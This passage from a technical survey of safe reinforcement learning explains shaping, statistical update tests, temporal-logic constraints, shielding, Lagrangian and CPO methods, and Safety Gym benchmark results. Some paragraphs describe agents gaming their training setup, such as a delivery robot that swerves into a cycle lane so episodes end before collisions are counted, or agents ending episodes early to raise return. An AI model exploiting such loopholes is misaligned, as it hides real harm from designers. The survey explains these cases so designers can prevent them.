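Ψ(s) = r_target(s) + r_target(s) · r_comfort(s)

Comfort counts for more as the cart gets closer to the target. At each step from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s). In the discounted sum over T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and leave γᵀΨ(s_T) − Ψ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only −Ψ(s₀) remains. No policy can change that term, so the shaping speeds up learning without changing which policies are optimal.

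But comfort therefore has no influence on the optimum. If a smooth policy and a jerky one have the same costs and reach the target equally fast, their total rewards are equal. The shaping may lead the agent to the smooth policy during training, but a designer who wants to be sure of a smooth ride has to add comfort to the reward itself or set a limit for it.

### A test before each update

Berducci and Grosu train the policy by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that recorded runs suggest will raise the return. Even a small adjustment can make the policy much worse, so they test the new policy before the agent uses it:

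1. Record episodes with the current policy π and split them into training and test episodes.
2. Update a copy of the policy, π′, on the training episodes.
3. Use the test episodes to calculate an upper bound on each expected cost of π′.
4. Adopt π′ if every bound is within its threshold. Otherwise update it further and test again, and keep π if no candidate passes within a set number of attempts.

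The threshold is either a level that the user accepts or the estimated cost of π.

Since the test episodes come from π, the algorithm has to estimate what π′ would have done. It multiplies the cost of each episode by a weight, the product of π′(a | s)/π(a | s) over all steps. This correction, called importance sampling, gives the right answer on average, but the weights can vary enormously. If π′ is 2 per cent more likely than π to take each recorded action, an episode of 200 steps gets a weight of about 52. Candidates that differ much from the current policy therefore have noisy estimates and high upper bounds, so they seldom pass.

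For n test episodes with an average weighted cost ρ̂ and a standard deviation σ, the upper bound is

ρ̂ + t · σ / √n

where t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on the required confidence. With k safety requirements and a permitted error probability δ, each bound may be wrong with probability δ/k. For three requirements and δ = 0.05, each has a confidence of about 98.3 per cent. The probability that any of the three costs has risen is then at most 0.05.

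The 0.05 figure is the permitted probability of an error in the test, not of an accident. If the old policy's performance is the threshold and that policy drops the pole in nine runs out of ten, a new policy that does the same is acceptable. The figure also applies only to a single test. The algorithm may test several candidates on the same episodes, and it repeats the procedure after every update, so the probability of at least one harmful update during training can be well above 0.05.

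The bound is also unreliable when violations are rare. If no test episode contains a violation, the weighted costs and their standard deviation are all 0. The upper bound is then 0 too, so the candidate passes however dangerous it is. With a true violation rate of 1 per cent, more than a third of batches of 100 episodes contain no violation. Berducci and Grosu assume that the estimates are normally distributed, which they consider reasonable for large samples, but when violations are rare the sample has to be very large.

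### The cart-pole experiments

Berducci and Grosu evaluated the shaping and the update test separately. They tested the shaping on the cart-pole task with the obstacle and on a two-legged walker with one safety, one target and four comfort requirements. They compared their reward with two others derived from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Each curve averages five training runs.

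Policies trained on different rewards were compared using a score that gave each episode 1 point for meeting all safety requirements, 0.5 for the target and up to 0.25 for comfort. An episode with at least 1.5 points has met the whole specification. An average of 1.5 doesn't mean that every episode met it, because six perfect episodes (1.75 points each) and one with no points also average 1.5.

The experiment on the update test used a simpler task in which the cart had to stay near a target and keep the pole balanced for 200 steps. It compared the algorithm with ordinary policy gradient, again over five runs, with δ = 0.05. At a learning rate of 0.025, both raised the return and lowered the cost, and ordinary policy gradient was faster. At 0.25, the cost under ordinary policy gradient swung widely from update to update. With the update test, the cost fell steadily apart from small fluctuations,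 and the return reached the optimum.

The test can therefore prevent the damage caused by a badly chosen learning rate, but it slows learning when the rate is well chosen. The experiment does not show how well the test works with many requirements, because the pole's balance is the only safety requirement described for this task. There is also no comparison with another constrained algorithm. Berducci and Grosu propose a version that trains on episodes simulated by a learned model, but they leave its evaluation to future work.

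Training starts from a random policy, so the agent has to drop the pole many times before it learns not to. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) see this as a general weakness of binary costs, which carry no information about danger until a violation occurs. They replace the indicator with a graded penalty. After a robot collides while driving forward, their method samples similar situations and measures how often the policy would drive forward again. In their robot experiments, agents trained with this penalty visited far fewer unsafe states than agents trained with indicator costs. However, the designer must know enough about the robot, such as its size and speed, to specify which situations are similar.

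### Stating the required confidence

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) uses a different test, which also works when the data contain no violations. The designer specifies the minimum probability that an episode is safe and the confidence required in that result. The required probability allows for randomness in the environment, which more data cannot remove, and the required confidence allows for the limited number of test episodes.

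Before any testing, every probability of a safe episode between 0 and 1 counts as equally plausible. After s safe episodes and v episodes with a violation, the plausible values follow a Beta(s + 1, v + 1) distribution, which narrows as data accumulate. The confidence that the policy meets the requirement is the share of this distribution above the required probability. Testing continues until the policy either passes or fails with the required confidence.

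Suppose the required probability and confidence are both 0.95. If every episode is safe, the policy passes after 58 episodes, and a single violation typically raises this to 92. With a required probability of 0.999, it takes almost 3,000 safe episodes. A batch of 100 safe episodes would give an upper bound of zero in Berducci and Grosu's test, but here it gives a confidence of only 0.64 that the violation rate is below 1 per cent.

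The starting assumption puts 95 per cent of the weight on probabilities below 0.95, so the test is severe at first. One violation in the first six episodes is enough to fail the policy. A policy whose true probability of a safe episode is 0.96 would fail this way more than one time in five. This is cautious, but a designer may prefer to require a minimum number of episodes before any decision.

Belzner and Wirsing also use the confidence during training. The algorithm puts more weight on the return when confidence is high and more on avoiding violations when it is low. They don't claim that the agent is safe while it learns. They consider only one safety constraint, although they expect the extension to several to be straightforward.

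### Separate limits and joint risk

With several constraints, a designer has to decide whether to limit each risk separately or the combined risk. Suppose each of the cart-pole's three safety requirements has a limit of 0.05, with no discounting. If no run breaks more than one requirement, up to 15 per cent of runs can contain a violation. If violations are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3 per cent. It falls to 5 per cent only if the three violations always occur together.

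Ending the episode at the first violation gives the highest of these figures. Unless two violations happen in the same step, each run records at most one, so the recorded rates add up to the joint risk.

A designer who wants a joint risk of at most 0.05 can divide it into three limits of about 0.017. This works whether or not violations tend to occur together, but may be too strict when they do. It also becomes impractical for long lists. With 200 requirements, each limit would be 0.00025, or one violation in 4,000 runs, and testing a rate that low takes many thousands of runs.

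A designer could instead add an indicator that equals 1 when the agent violates any requirement, and give it a limit of 0.05. The agent could then reach that limit through one kind of violation alone, possibly the most harmful. For a delivery robot, the designer could combine this limit with a much lower separate limit on collisions with pedestrians.

### What happens after the first violation

Berducci and Grosu end the episode after a safety violation because it invalidates the whole run. If the deployed system would keep running after a violation, ending the episode leaves later violations uncounted, and the agent can exploit this when each requirement has its own limit.

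Suppose a delivery robot has separate limits of 0.05 for hitting pedestrians and for driving in the cycle lane. In 8 runs out of 100, it comes to a crowded corner where its policy always leads to a collision, which breaks the collision limit. The robot can learn to meet both limits by swerving into the cycle lane just before the corner in half of these runs. Each swerve ends the episode, so training records four cycle-lane violations and four collisions. If the deployed robot drives on after each swerve, all eight collisions still happen.

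To prevent this, the designer can let episodes continue and record each requirement's first violation separately. Belzner and Wirsing instead add up the costs of all violating steps in an episode, which gives the learning algorithm more information. When they verify the policy, they check only whether the total is zero. But if episodes continue, the agent no longer loses the rest of its reward after a violation, which removes a deterrent. Marchesini and colleagues trained robots with obstacles that ended the episode and with obstacles that the robot could drive through at a cost. They regard the second kind as the main challenge, because a robot can earn more reward by cutting through an obstacle.

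The deterrent works only if the rewards the agent would miss are positive. In the tank problem they were zero or negative, so an early error could improve the return. Berducci and Grosu avoid this with a task reward that is never negative.

Their shaping term can bring the problem back if the potential of the final state is not zero. With a constant potential of 1.5 and γ = 0.99, each step adds −0.015. Ending the episode now instead of in 100 steps would raise the agent's return by about 0.94, almost as much as the reward for a step at the target. If the final potential is zero, the last step subtracts the remaining potential, which removes the advantage of ending early.

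### Requirements that depend on the past

So far, every indicator has depended on the state that the agent enters. Some requirements also depend on what happened earlier, for example "after touching a person, the robot must not drive until someone has inspected it". If the state contains only the robot's position, its battery charge and the colour of the traffic light, the same state can be harmless in one run and a violation in another, but an indicator calculated from it has the same value in both.

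An automaton, a small machine with a few states of its own that change according to what happens at each step, can supply the missing memory. Three states are enough for the inspection rule, and the table shows the next state for each event. A step with contact counts as contact even if the robot was driving.

| Current state | Contact | Inspection | Driving | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Suspended | Clear | Clear | Clear |
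| Suspended | Suspended | Clear | Violated | Suspended |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Suppose the robot drives, touches someone, waits and drives on. Starting from Clear, the automaton moves through Clear, Suspended, Suspended and Violated. If an inspection replaces the wait, the sequence is Clear, Suspended, Clear, Clear.

The designer then combines the environment's state s and the automaton's state q into a pair (s, q). *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives the general construction, in which s changes with its usual probabilities and q follows the automaton's rules. The pair contains everything relevant about the past, so the process is an ordinary MDP again. The error indicator is 1 on the move into Violated and 0 otherwise. The policy also has to observe q, because when the robot should wait depends on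 it.

The extra memory makes learning harder because this automaton can triple the number of states, and ten of the same size can multiply it by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Many combinations may never occur, so Hahn and colleagues construct only those the agent encounters.

### Goals that never expire

Other requirements cannot fail at any particular step. If a robot must keep returning to its charger, no finite delay violates the requirement, because the robot could still return later. For such a requirement, the automaton marks certain moves as accepting, and a run meets the requirement if it contains infinitely many of them. Requirements that a finite automaton can check on infinite runs in this way are called ω-regular.

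Hahn and colleagues translate several ω-regular requirements, ranked by priority, into a single reward. The agent's state includes one automaton for each requirement and one bit for each automaton, which switches to 1 at an accepting move. The agent can choose to reset the bits to 0. Each time it does, there is a small probability that the run ends and the agent receives a weighted sum of the bits before the reset, with larger weights for higher priorities. If this probability is small enough, a few accepting moves early in the run add almost nothing to the expected reward, whereas an agent whose run keeps producing them is certain to receive a reward eventually.

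In a finite MDP, suitable weights provably make the agent respect the priorities. These weights depend on the environment, as one grid world shows. In it, a robot moves two squares with probability p and one square otherwise. It has to keep visiting certain squares and avoid dangerous ones. If visiting has priority, the robot keeps visiting the required squares with certainty and avoids danger with probability 1 − p(1 − p). If safety has priority, it avoids danger with certainty but keeps visiting the required squares only with probability p.

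Suppose safety has weight w and visiting has weight 1. The safety-first strategy scores w + p, and the visiting-first strategy scores w(1 − p(1 − p)) + 1. Safety-first scores higher only if w is above 1/p, which is 2 for p = 0.5 and 10 for p = 0.1. A designer who doesn't know p cannot tell whether a given weight is large enough. A fixed penalty has the same problem. Lexicographic learning algorithms avoid it by keeping the signals separate.

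Instead of giving a temporal requirement a weight, a designer can demand that it hold with probability 1 and maximise the reward among the policies that comply. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, show that this problem may have no optimal solution. Imagine a robot that has to report to the depot for good at some point, but can first make as many deliveries as it likes. Each delivery takes two steps and earns 1, starting in step 1 if the count begins at 0. After k deliveries, the total discounted reward is

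γ(1 − γ²ᵏ) / (1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9, the discounted return is 3.09 for five deliveries, 4.16 for ten and 4.67 for twenty. Each additional delivery increases the return, which approaches a limit of about 4.74. Only a robot that never reports to the depot reaches this limit, and never reporting violates the requirement.

The difficulty comes from requirements that the agent can postpone. If the agent only has to stay within a set of safe states, an optimal policy exists whenever that requirement is attainable. Berducci and Grosu's safety requirements are all of this kind, and their cart must reach its target by a deadline, so it can't postpone that indefinitely.

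Without a deadline, Zeitler and colleagues can still find a policy whose reward is within any chosen margin ε of the limit. The agent maximises reward for a fixed number of steps, avoiding states from which it could no longer be certain of meeting the requirement, and then switches to a policy that meets it. For γ = 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 per step and ε = 0.1, 43 steps are enough. Such a policy technically satisfies the requirement, but the smaller the margin, the later the agent switches, so a designer who cares when the robot reports should set a deadline.

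Zeitler and colleagues trained simulated aircraft to follow a leader, keep a safe distance and reach a target region. They set the penalty for missing the goal so that, even after discounting, it was as large as the greatest possible total reward. With this penalty, policies trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, succeeded in 100 per cent of test episodes in all three scenarios. Without it, the success rates were 2, 20 and 0 per cent. CPO, a constrained algorithm that received violations as a separate cost, reached 100, 0 and 12 per cent, though it trained for about 2 million steps instead of 8 million.

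A perfect test score does not establish that a policy succeeds with probability 1. After 100 successful episodes, the number used for the learning curves, Belzner and Wirsing's method gives a confidence of 0.64 that the policy fails less than 1 per cent of the time. The penalty doesn't rule out such failures either. A policy that misses the goal in one episode in a hundred has an expected penalty of only 1 per cent of the greatest possible reward, so a slightly higher reward could offset it.

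### Enforcing limits during training

The methods described so far allow violations while the agent is learning. Shielding is meant to prevent these violations by using a program, called a shield, to restrict the agent's choices both in training and in use. *SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a shield for probabilistic temporal constraints, including nested constraints.

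In their experiments, the constraint required that, with probability at least q, the agent always stay in states from which it has at least a 0.6 chance of never reaching an unsafe state. A designer might want a human to take over in any other state. From an unsafe state, that chance is zero, so the constraint also limits the probability of ever reaching one to 1 − q.

A plain limit on risk cannot replace such a constraint. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows this with an example in which both thresholds are 7/12. The safest policy avoids the unsafe states with probability 3/4. But half of the time it passes through a state where its chance of staying safe is only 1/2, so it satisfies the inner condition throughout with probability 1/2 and fails the constraint. Another policy avoids the unsafe states with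 probability 2/3 and satisfies the inner condition throughout with the same probability, so it meets the constraint even though it is less safe overall.

The shield attaches a promised probability of safety to each state the agent reaches. When the agent acts, it sets new promises for all possible next states. Each must be attainable, and their average must be at least the current promise. Suppose the current promise is 0.9 and a risky action leads to either of two states with equal probability. If the best attainable probabilities there are 1 and 0.7, the average is 0.85, which is too low. But if another action is certain to be safe, the agent can take the risky one with probability 2/3 and the safe one otherwise, because 2/3 × 0.85 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.9.

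The shield limits how often the agent may take a dangerous action, without necessarily banning it. The agent's neural network proposes a probability for each action and a promise for each next state. If the proposal breaks the rules, the shield mixes it with a safe choice until the result follows them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the constraint therefore holds throughout training, even while the network's proposals are close to random.

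The experiments trained agents with q = 0.5 and q = 0.9 in four environments: a media-streaming buffer, a grid with bombs and two versions of Pac-Man. In the streaming task, the agent may choose the fast transmission rate in at most half of the steps. Because this requirement depends on past steps, the state includes a counter to track it. The results are reward curves from training, with three runs per setting, or five in the larger Pac-Man game. They show that the agent can learn under the shield, but without baselines they don't show how much reward it gives up compared with other methods.

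The method's guarantee requires the transition probabilities of everything that affects safety. Before training, the method uses them to calculate which promises are attainable in each state, and its current implementation requires discrete states. The calculation can leave out parts of the environment that affect only the reward. In Pac-Man, for example, it ignores the coins, although the larger game still has more than 100,000 states. If the real ghost moves differently from the one in the model, the shield will permit actions that are safe only in the model. Berducci and Grosu's test needs no such model, but it has to learn about violations from episodes in which they occur.

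## Cost budgets and learned penalties: the Safety Gym experiments

If a designer knows the transition probabilities and the state space is small, a linear program can find the best policy of a CMDP exactly, without trial and error. Most robot tasks meet neither condition, so algorithms usually add a penalty and adjust its weight until the agent meets its cost budget. In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing such algorithms.

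### Solving a small problem exactly

The unknowns in the linear program are the numbers x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The program is to

maximise Σ x(s, a)·r(s, a)

subject to

Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ x(s, a)·P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′,

Σ x(s, a)·cᵢ(s, a) ≤ dᵢ for every cost i, and x(s, a) ≥ 0.

Under the equation for s′, the agent is in s′ as often as it starts or arrives there. The solution gives the policy, which chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s.

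Suppose a robot carries parcels back and forth across one street, so it is always in the same state. Crossing directly earns 3 and causes a collision with probability 0.1. Crossing at the lights earns 2 and causes a collision with probability 0.02. The robot carries on after a collision, γ is 0.9, and the budget is 0.5 discounted collisions. If x₁ is the discounted number of direct crossings and x₂ the discounted number of crossings at the lights, the balance equation is x₁ + x₂ = 1 + 0.9(x₁ + x₂), so the total is 10. The best solution within the budget is x₁ = 3.75 and x₂ = 6.25, so the robot crosses directly with probability 0.375 and earns 23.75. Always using the lights would earn only 20 and cause 0.2 discounted collisions, which is 0.3 below the budget. Always crossing directly would cause twice as many collisions as the budget allows.

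The need for randomness follows from the geometry of linear programs. If a solution exists, one lies at a corner of the feasible region. With n states and k budgets, at most n + k variables are positive at a corner, one for each balance equation and budget. Every state the agent visits needs at least one positive variable, which leaves at most k for extra actions. Feinberg and Shwartz's result that k budgets require at most k extra actions follows from this count.

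The program also gives the rate at which value is traded for safety. Raising the street robot's budget by 0.1 allows 1.25 more direct crossings in place of crossings at the lights. This adds 1.25 to the value, a rate of 12.5 per unit of budget. Learning algorithms search for this rate without solving the program.

### From a budget to an adjustable penalty

With a single cost, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ·( C(π) − d ), with λ ≥ 0.

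Suppose the designer chooses π and an opponent then chooses λ to minimise L. If the policy exceeds the budget, the opponent can lower L without limit. If the policy meets the budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to V(π). Maximising this worst case over π therefore solves the original constrained problem.

For a CMDP with a feasible policy, and with randomised policies allowed, the best attainable result is the same if the opponent chooses first. This matters because, for a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant and the rest is the ordinary return for the reward r − λc. An algorithm can then alternate between two updates:

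1. Change the policy so as to raise its return for the reward r − λc.
2. Estimate the cost of the policy and set λ ← max(0, λ + η·( C(π) − d )), where η is a step size.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post announcing the benchmark, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate rather than a fixed fine, and the algorithm raises the fine until collisions fall to that rate. The same method can balance helpfulness against harm when training language models.

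Reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), which Tessler and colleagues published in 2019, updates the estimate of the penalised return fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so the policy has time to adapt to each penalty before the penalty changes. Their proof that the method converges to a feasible policy assumes that every local minimum of the cost is within the budget.

### Why the policy swings

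With a risk limit of 0.10, the delivery robot's policy A (value 10, risk 0.20) gives L = 10 − 0.10λ, and policy B (value 7, risk 0.05) gives L = 7 + 0.05λ. As with a fixed penalty, the best of the robot's four policies changes from A to B at λ = 20, so the highest attainable L falls until that point and rises afterwards. Its minimum is 8, which is also the value of the best mixture of A and B. The multiplier λ settles at 20, the correct penalty per unit of risk.

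At that value, however, the slightest change in λ decides between A and B. With η = 10, each update with A raises λ by 1 and each update with B lowers it by 0.5. Starting from λ = 19.7, the robot follows A once, which raises λ to 20.7, and then B twice, which brings it back to 19.7. The multiplier stays within 0.7 of its correct value, yet the robot keeps switching between risks of 0.20 and 0.05 and never has the permitted risk of 0.10.

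A neural network changes its behaviour more gradually, but the delay makes the swings longer. Suppose the robot needs ten more updates to change policy once λ has crossed 20. It then follows A until λ reaches 30, and follows B until λ drops to 15. Each cycle has 15 updates with A and 30 with B. The average risk is still 0.10, but the robot spends 15 updates in a row at twice the limit.

A smaller step size narrows the swings in λ, but λ then takes longer to reach its correct value. Starting from λ = 0, this takes 20 updates with η = 10 and 200 with η = 1, and the robot follows the dangerous policy A until then.

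Setting λ to its exact best value would be worse than adjusting it in small steps. The Lagrangian is linear in λ, so for a given policy the best λ is 0 if the cost is below the budget and the highest permitted value if it is above. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this response "bang-bang" and propose a multiplier rule that avoids it. With this rule, the average cost was within the budget in all six of their test settings.

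### Averaging the policies

In the example, the robot follows A in one update out of three, the same proportion as in the best mixture. A designer can therefore save every policy produced during training and pick one at random before each run.

The update rule shows how good this average is. After n updates, λ is at least its starting value plus η times the sum of all the excesses C(π) − d. Rearranging this gives

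average excess ≤ (λₙ − λ₀) / (ηn).

With λ₀ = 0, λₙ = 20 and η = 10, the mixture exceeds the risk limit by at most 0.01 after 200 updates and by at most 0.001 after 2,000. The excess comes from the 20 updates with A at the start, which make up a smaller share of the mixture as the number of updates grows.

For large neural networks, this means storing many copies, and averaging their weights instead doesn't generally produce the same behaviour. Like any mixture of A and B, the result meets the limit only on average.

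### Damping the multiplier

Control engineers know the ordinary multiplier update as integral control, because λ is a running sum of past excesses. Such a sum reacts late: λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the budget, even if the cost is already falling fast. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel replaced it with a PID controller, which adds a term proportional to the current excess and a term for its rate of change:

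λ = max( 0, K_I·(sum of excesses) + K_P·(current excess) + K_D·(change in excess) )

When the robot changes from A to B, its excess drops from 0.10 to −0.05. With K_P = 50, the proportional term alone lowers λ by 7.5 at once, whereas the ordinary rule in the example needs 15 updates.

Researchers were still trying to reduce the oscillation in 2026, when two papers proposed new methods. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* presents a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. It includes the ordinary and PID rules as special cases and has so far been tested only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* deals with algorithms that learn a different multiplier for each state. Oscillation is worse in these algorithms, partly because a neural network may extend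 the high penalty near a hazard to safe places close by. The paper proposes a method based on the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty that responds to a violation before the multiplier has built up.

Damping can hold λ steady at 20, but it cannot create a policy with a risk of 0.10 if the agent can only choose between A and B. Damping works best when the policy can move smoothly between them, for example by changing the probability of crossing away from the lights.

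### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel published in 2017, has no running multiplier. At each update, it looks for a new policy within a trust region, a set of policies so similar to the current one that data from the current policy can still predict their results. The problem at each update is to

maximise the estimated return of π′ subject to estimated C(π′) ≤ d and D(π, π′) ≤ δ,

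where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities of the two policies differ. The algorithm approximates return and cost by straight lines and the divergence by a quadratic function, which makes the problem solvable even for a large network.

Suppose the budget is 25 and the current cost is 23. If the best step for the return would raise the cost by 5, CPO takes the best step that raises it by no more than 2. If the current cost is 30 and no step inside the trust region brings it down to 25, CPO takes the step that lowers the cost most, regardless of the return. Each update calculates its penalty weight from scratch, so excesses from earlier updates cannot accumulate and push the policy past the budget.

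Achiam and colleagues proved that one exact update exceeds the budget by at most √(2δ)·γε / (1 − γ)². Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from choosing a single action with the new policy instead of the old one. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1,400ε. The total discounted cost of a binary signal cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out no possible cost when ε is above about 0.07. The approximations add further error.

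### Robots, hazards and a budget of 25

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the Safety Gym tasks and the first results. They object to fixed penalties because the right penalty is difficult to choose in advance and because a fixed penalty takes no account of violations during training. They also expect safety signals to be reusable. For example, a cost for striking a person applies when assembling either of two products, whereas a reward for assembling one is of little use for the other.

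Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a plane, Car has two driven wheels and Doggo walks on four legs. Each can have one of three tasks: reaching a series of goals, pressing a series of buttons or pushing a box to a series of goals. The surroundings contain up to five kinds of danger:

- hazards, which are marked areas that the robot should not enter
- vases, which are fragile objects that it should not touch or move
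- pillars, which are fixed obstacles
- buttons other than the one it should press
- gremlins, which are moving objects that it should not touch

Combining the robots and tasks with two obstacle densities gives 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at random before each episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route.

Safety Gym provides a separate binary signal for each kind of danger, but for the experiments Ray and colleagues merged these into a single indicator that is 1 if anything unsafe happens in a step. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and its expected undiscounted total cost must not exceed 25.

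Ray and colleagues compared two standard algorithms that ignore the cost, PPO and TRPO, with Lagrangian versions of both and with CPO. The Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps and the Doggo agents for 100 million, with three training runs per environment. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, relative to PPO. Excess cost is how far the final policy's cost exceeds 25, and training cost is the average cost per step over all of training.

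| Algorithm | Return | Final excess cost | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian versions came close to the budget but lost two thirds or more of the return. CPO kept most of the return but also most of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to meet the budget to approximation errors, and note that this result contradicts the original CPO paper, which found that CPO did better than the Lagrangian method.

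The averages hide large differences between robots. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57 per cent of PPO's return. With Doggo, it earned 5 per cent and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing. Both had almost no excess cost with Doggo, but a robot that barely performs its task can easily meet a budget. Doggo did learn to walk when trained by PPO without a budget, so the difficulty was in learning to walk and avoid obstacles at the same time.

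These numbers are a poor basis for choosing an algorithm today. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and warned that better ones might exist. They also left out a part of the original CPO that predicts failures.

### Later benchmarks

Safety Gym depended on a software library that received no updates after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt and extended the tasks and tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments. They also found that CPO's results depended heavily on the implementation. On the easier goal task for the Point robot, CPO's final cost was 1.10 times the budget in their version and 1.99 times the budget in the version OpenAI released with Safety Gym.

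Ji and colleagues also observed the oscillation directly. During training, PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung further above and below the budget than CPO's, and adding a PID controller reduced the time it spent far above the budget. But in their results for 20 navigation tasks, the final policy met the budget on fewer tasks with the PID version (9) than with PPO-Lagrangian (14). CPO's final policy met it on 8 tasks and RCPO's on 7.

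*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive recent comparison. Its simulator runs on GPUs and finished in two weeks experiments that they estimate would take close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium. They trained seven safe algorithms and ordinary PPO on eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, usually with ten runs per setting, and the budget was again 25. The winner in each setting is the algorithm with the highest reward among those that meet the budget.

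| Algorithm | How it handles the cost | Wins (of 24) | Settings within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | Lagrange multiplier | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | Multiplier with PID controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty weight after violations | 8 | 71% |
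| FOCOPS | Constrained update in a trust region | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Improves reward or cost, depending on the budget | 3 | 58% |

No algorithm is best on both measures. P3O earns the highest reward most often but exceeds the budget in more than a quarter of the settings, whereas the plain Lagrangian method is the most reliable at staying within budget but rarely earns the highest reward. As in the results of Ji and colleagues, the PID controller makes training smoother but the final policy less dependable. Part of this may be luck, because if a policy's cost swings around the budget, its final cost depends on where in the cycle training stops.

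The rankings can also change with settings unrelated to safety. On the box-pushing task, reducing PPO's limit on the size of an update from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. Results are also less certain with fewer runs. The 95 per cent confidence interval extended on average about 40 per cent either side of the mean with three runs, the number used in the Safety Gym experiments, and 22 per cent with five.

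Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPOLag with budgets of 15 and 35. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward by more than loosening it to 35 increased it, so reward falls faster as the limit gets stricter. Learning from camera images remains mostly unsolved. On five of the eight tasks, even PPO without a budget learned nothing useful from images, and on the other three the safe algorithms earned less reward and had more trouble meeting the budget.

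### How much harm a budget of 25 allows

A robot that meets the Safety Gym budget may still do something unsafe in every episode. An expected cost of 25 could come from 25 unsafe steps in each episode, or from 1,000 unsafe steps in one episode out of forty and none in the others. The probability of at least one violation in an episode is 1 in the first case and 0.025 in the second, and any value in between is possible. Limiting the average cost of the worst episodes, rather than of all episodes, would distinguish these two cases.

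Wachi and colleagues describe a conservative replacement for a limit on the probability of a violation, which is to limit the expected number of violations instead. With a budget of 25, this does not restrict the probability at all, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Guaranteeing a probability of at most 0.01 this way would require a budget of 0.01, which is 2,500 times smaller. The smaller budget would also be harder to check. Tomilin and colleagues average the cost over 128 test episodes, whereas Belzner and Wirsing's test would need 298 episodes without a violation to give 95 per cent confidence that the probability is below 0.01.

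The merged indicator also loses information. Rolling through a hazard for 25 steps counts the same as 25 separate collisions with gremlins, and hitting a pillar and a vase in the same step counts the same as hitting only one.

A budget may also be too generous to be a useful test. On two of the easiest CRAX tasks, walking under a low ceiling and walking along a path with hazards, PPO stayed within the budget even though it ignores the cost. All the safe algorithms pass these tasks too, but that isn't evidence that they control the cost.

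### Violations during training

The budget applies only to the final policy. Ray and colleagues measure violations during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps. An agent that stayed at the budget throughout training would have a cost rate of 25/1,000, or 0.025. At that rate, a Point robot would still take 250,000 unsafe steps over its 10 million training steps.

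Tomilin and colleagues measure only the cost above the budget, averaged over training and divided by 25. Suppose one agent has a cost of 25 in every episode, and another alternates between 0 and 50. Both have a cost rate of 0.025, but the excess measure is 0 for the steady agent and 0.5 for the other. The cost rate therefore does not show oscillation, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. But the excess measure does not count the 25 unsafe steps in each of the steady agent's episodes, so the cost rate is the better measure where every violation hurts someone.

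Tomilin and colleagues compared four algorithms, and P3O had the most excess on seven of the eight easiest tasks. On the task where a humanoid robot has to run within a speed limit, P3O exceeded the budget by more than 25 on average. PPOLag and PPOPID also exceeded the budget during training on this task, although all three met it in the end. PPOPID had less excess than PPOLag on every task where either had any, so damping helps during training.

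Better control of the multiplier cannot eliminate these violations, because the agent still learns what is dangerous by encountering it. Ray and colleagues expected algorithms that remember past violations or predict future ones to do better.

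## Rare and severe failures: the MESA risk critic and tail measures

Algorithms usually train a neural network as a risk critic to predict violations. Geibel and Wysotzki combined estimated risk and expected reward into one score, whereas later methods compare the estimated risk with a threshold before each action. This helps against errors that either happen or don't. Where costs add up or differ in severity, a designer may also want to limit the cost of the worst episodes, which requires a different measure.

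### The update rule and the threshold test

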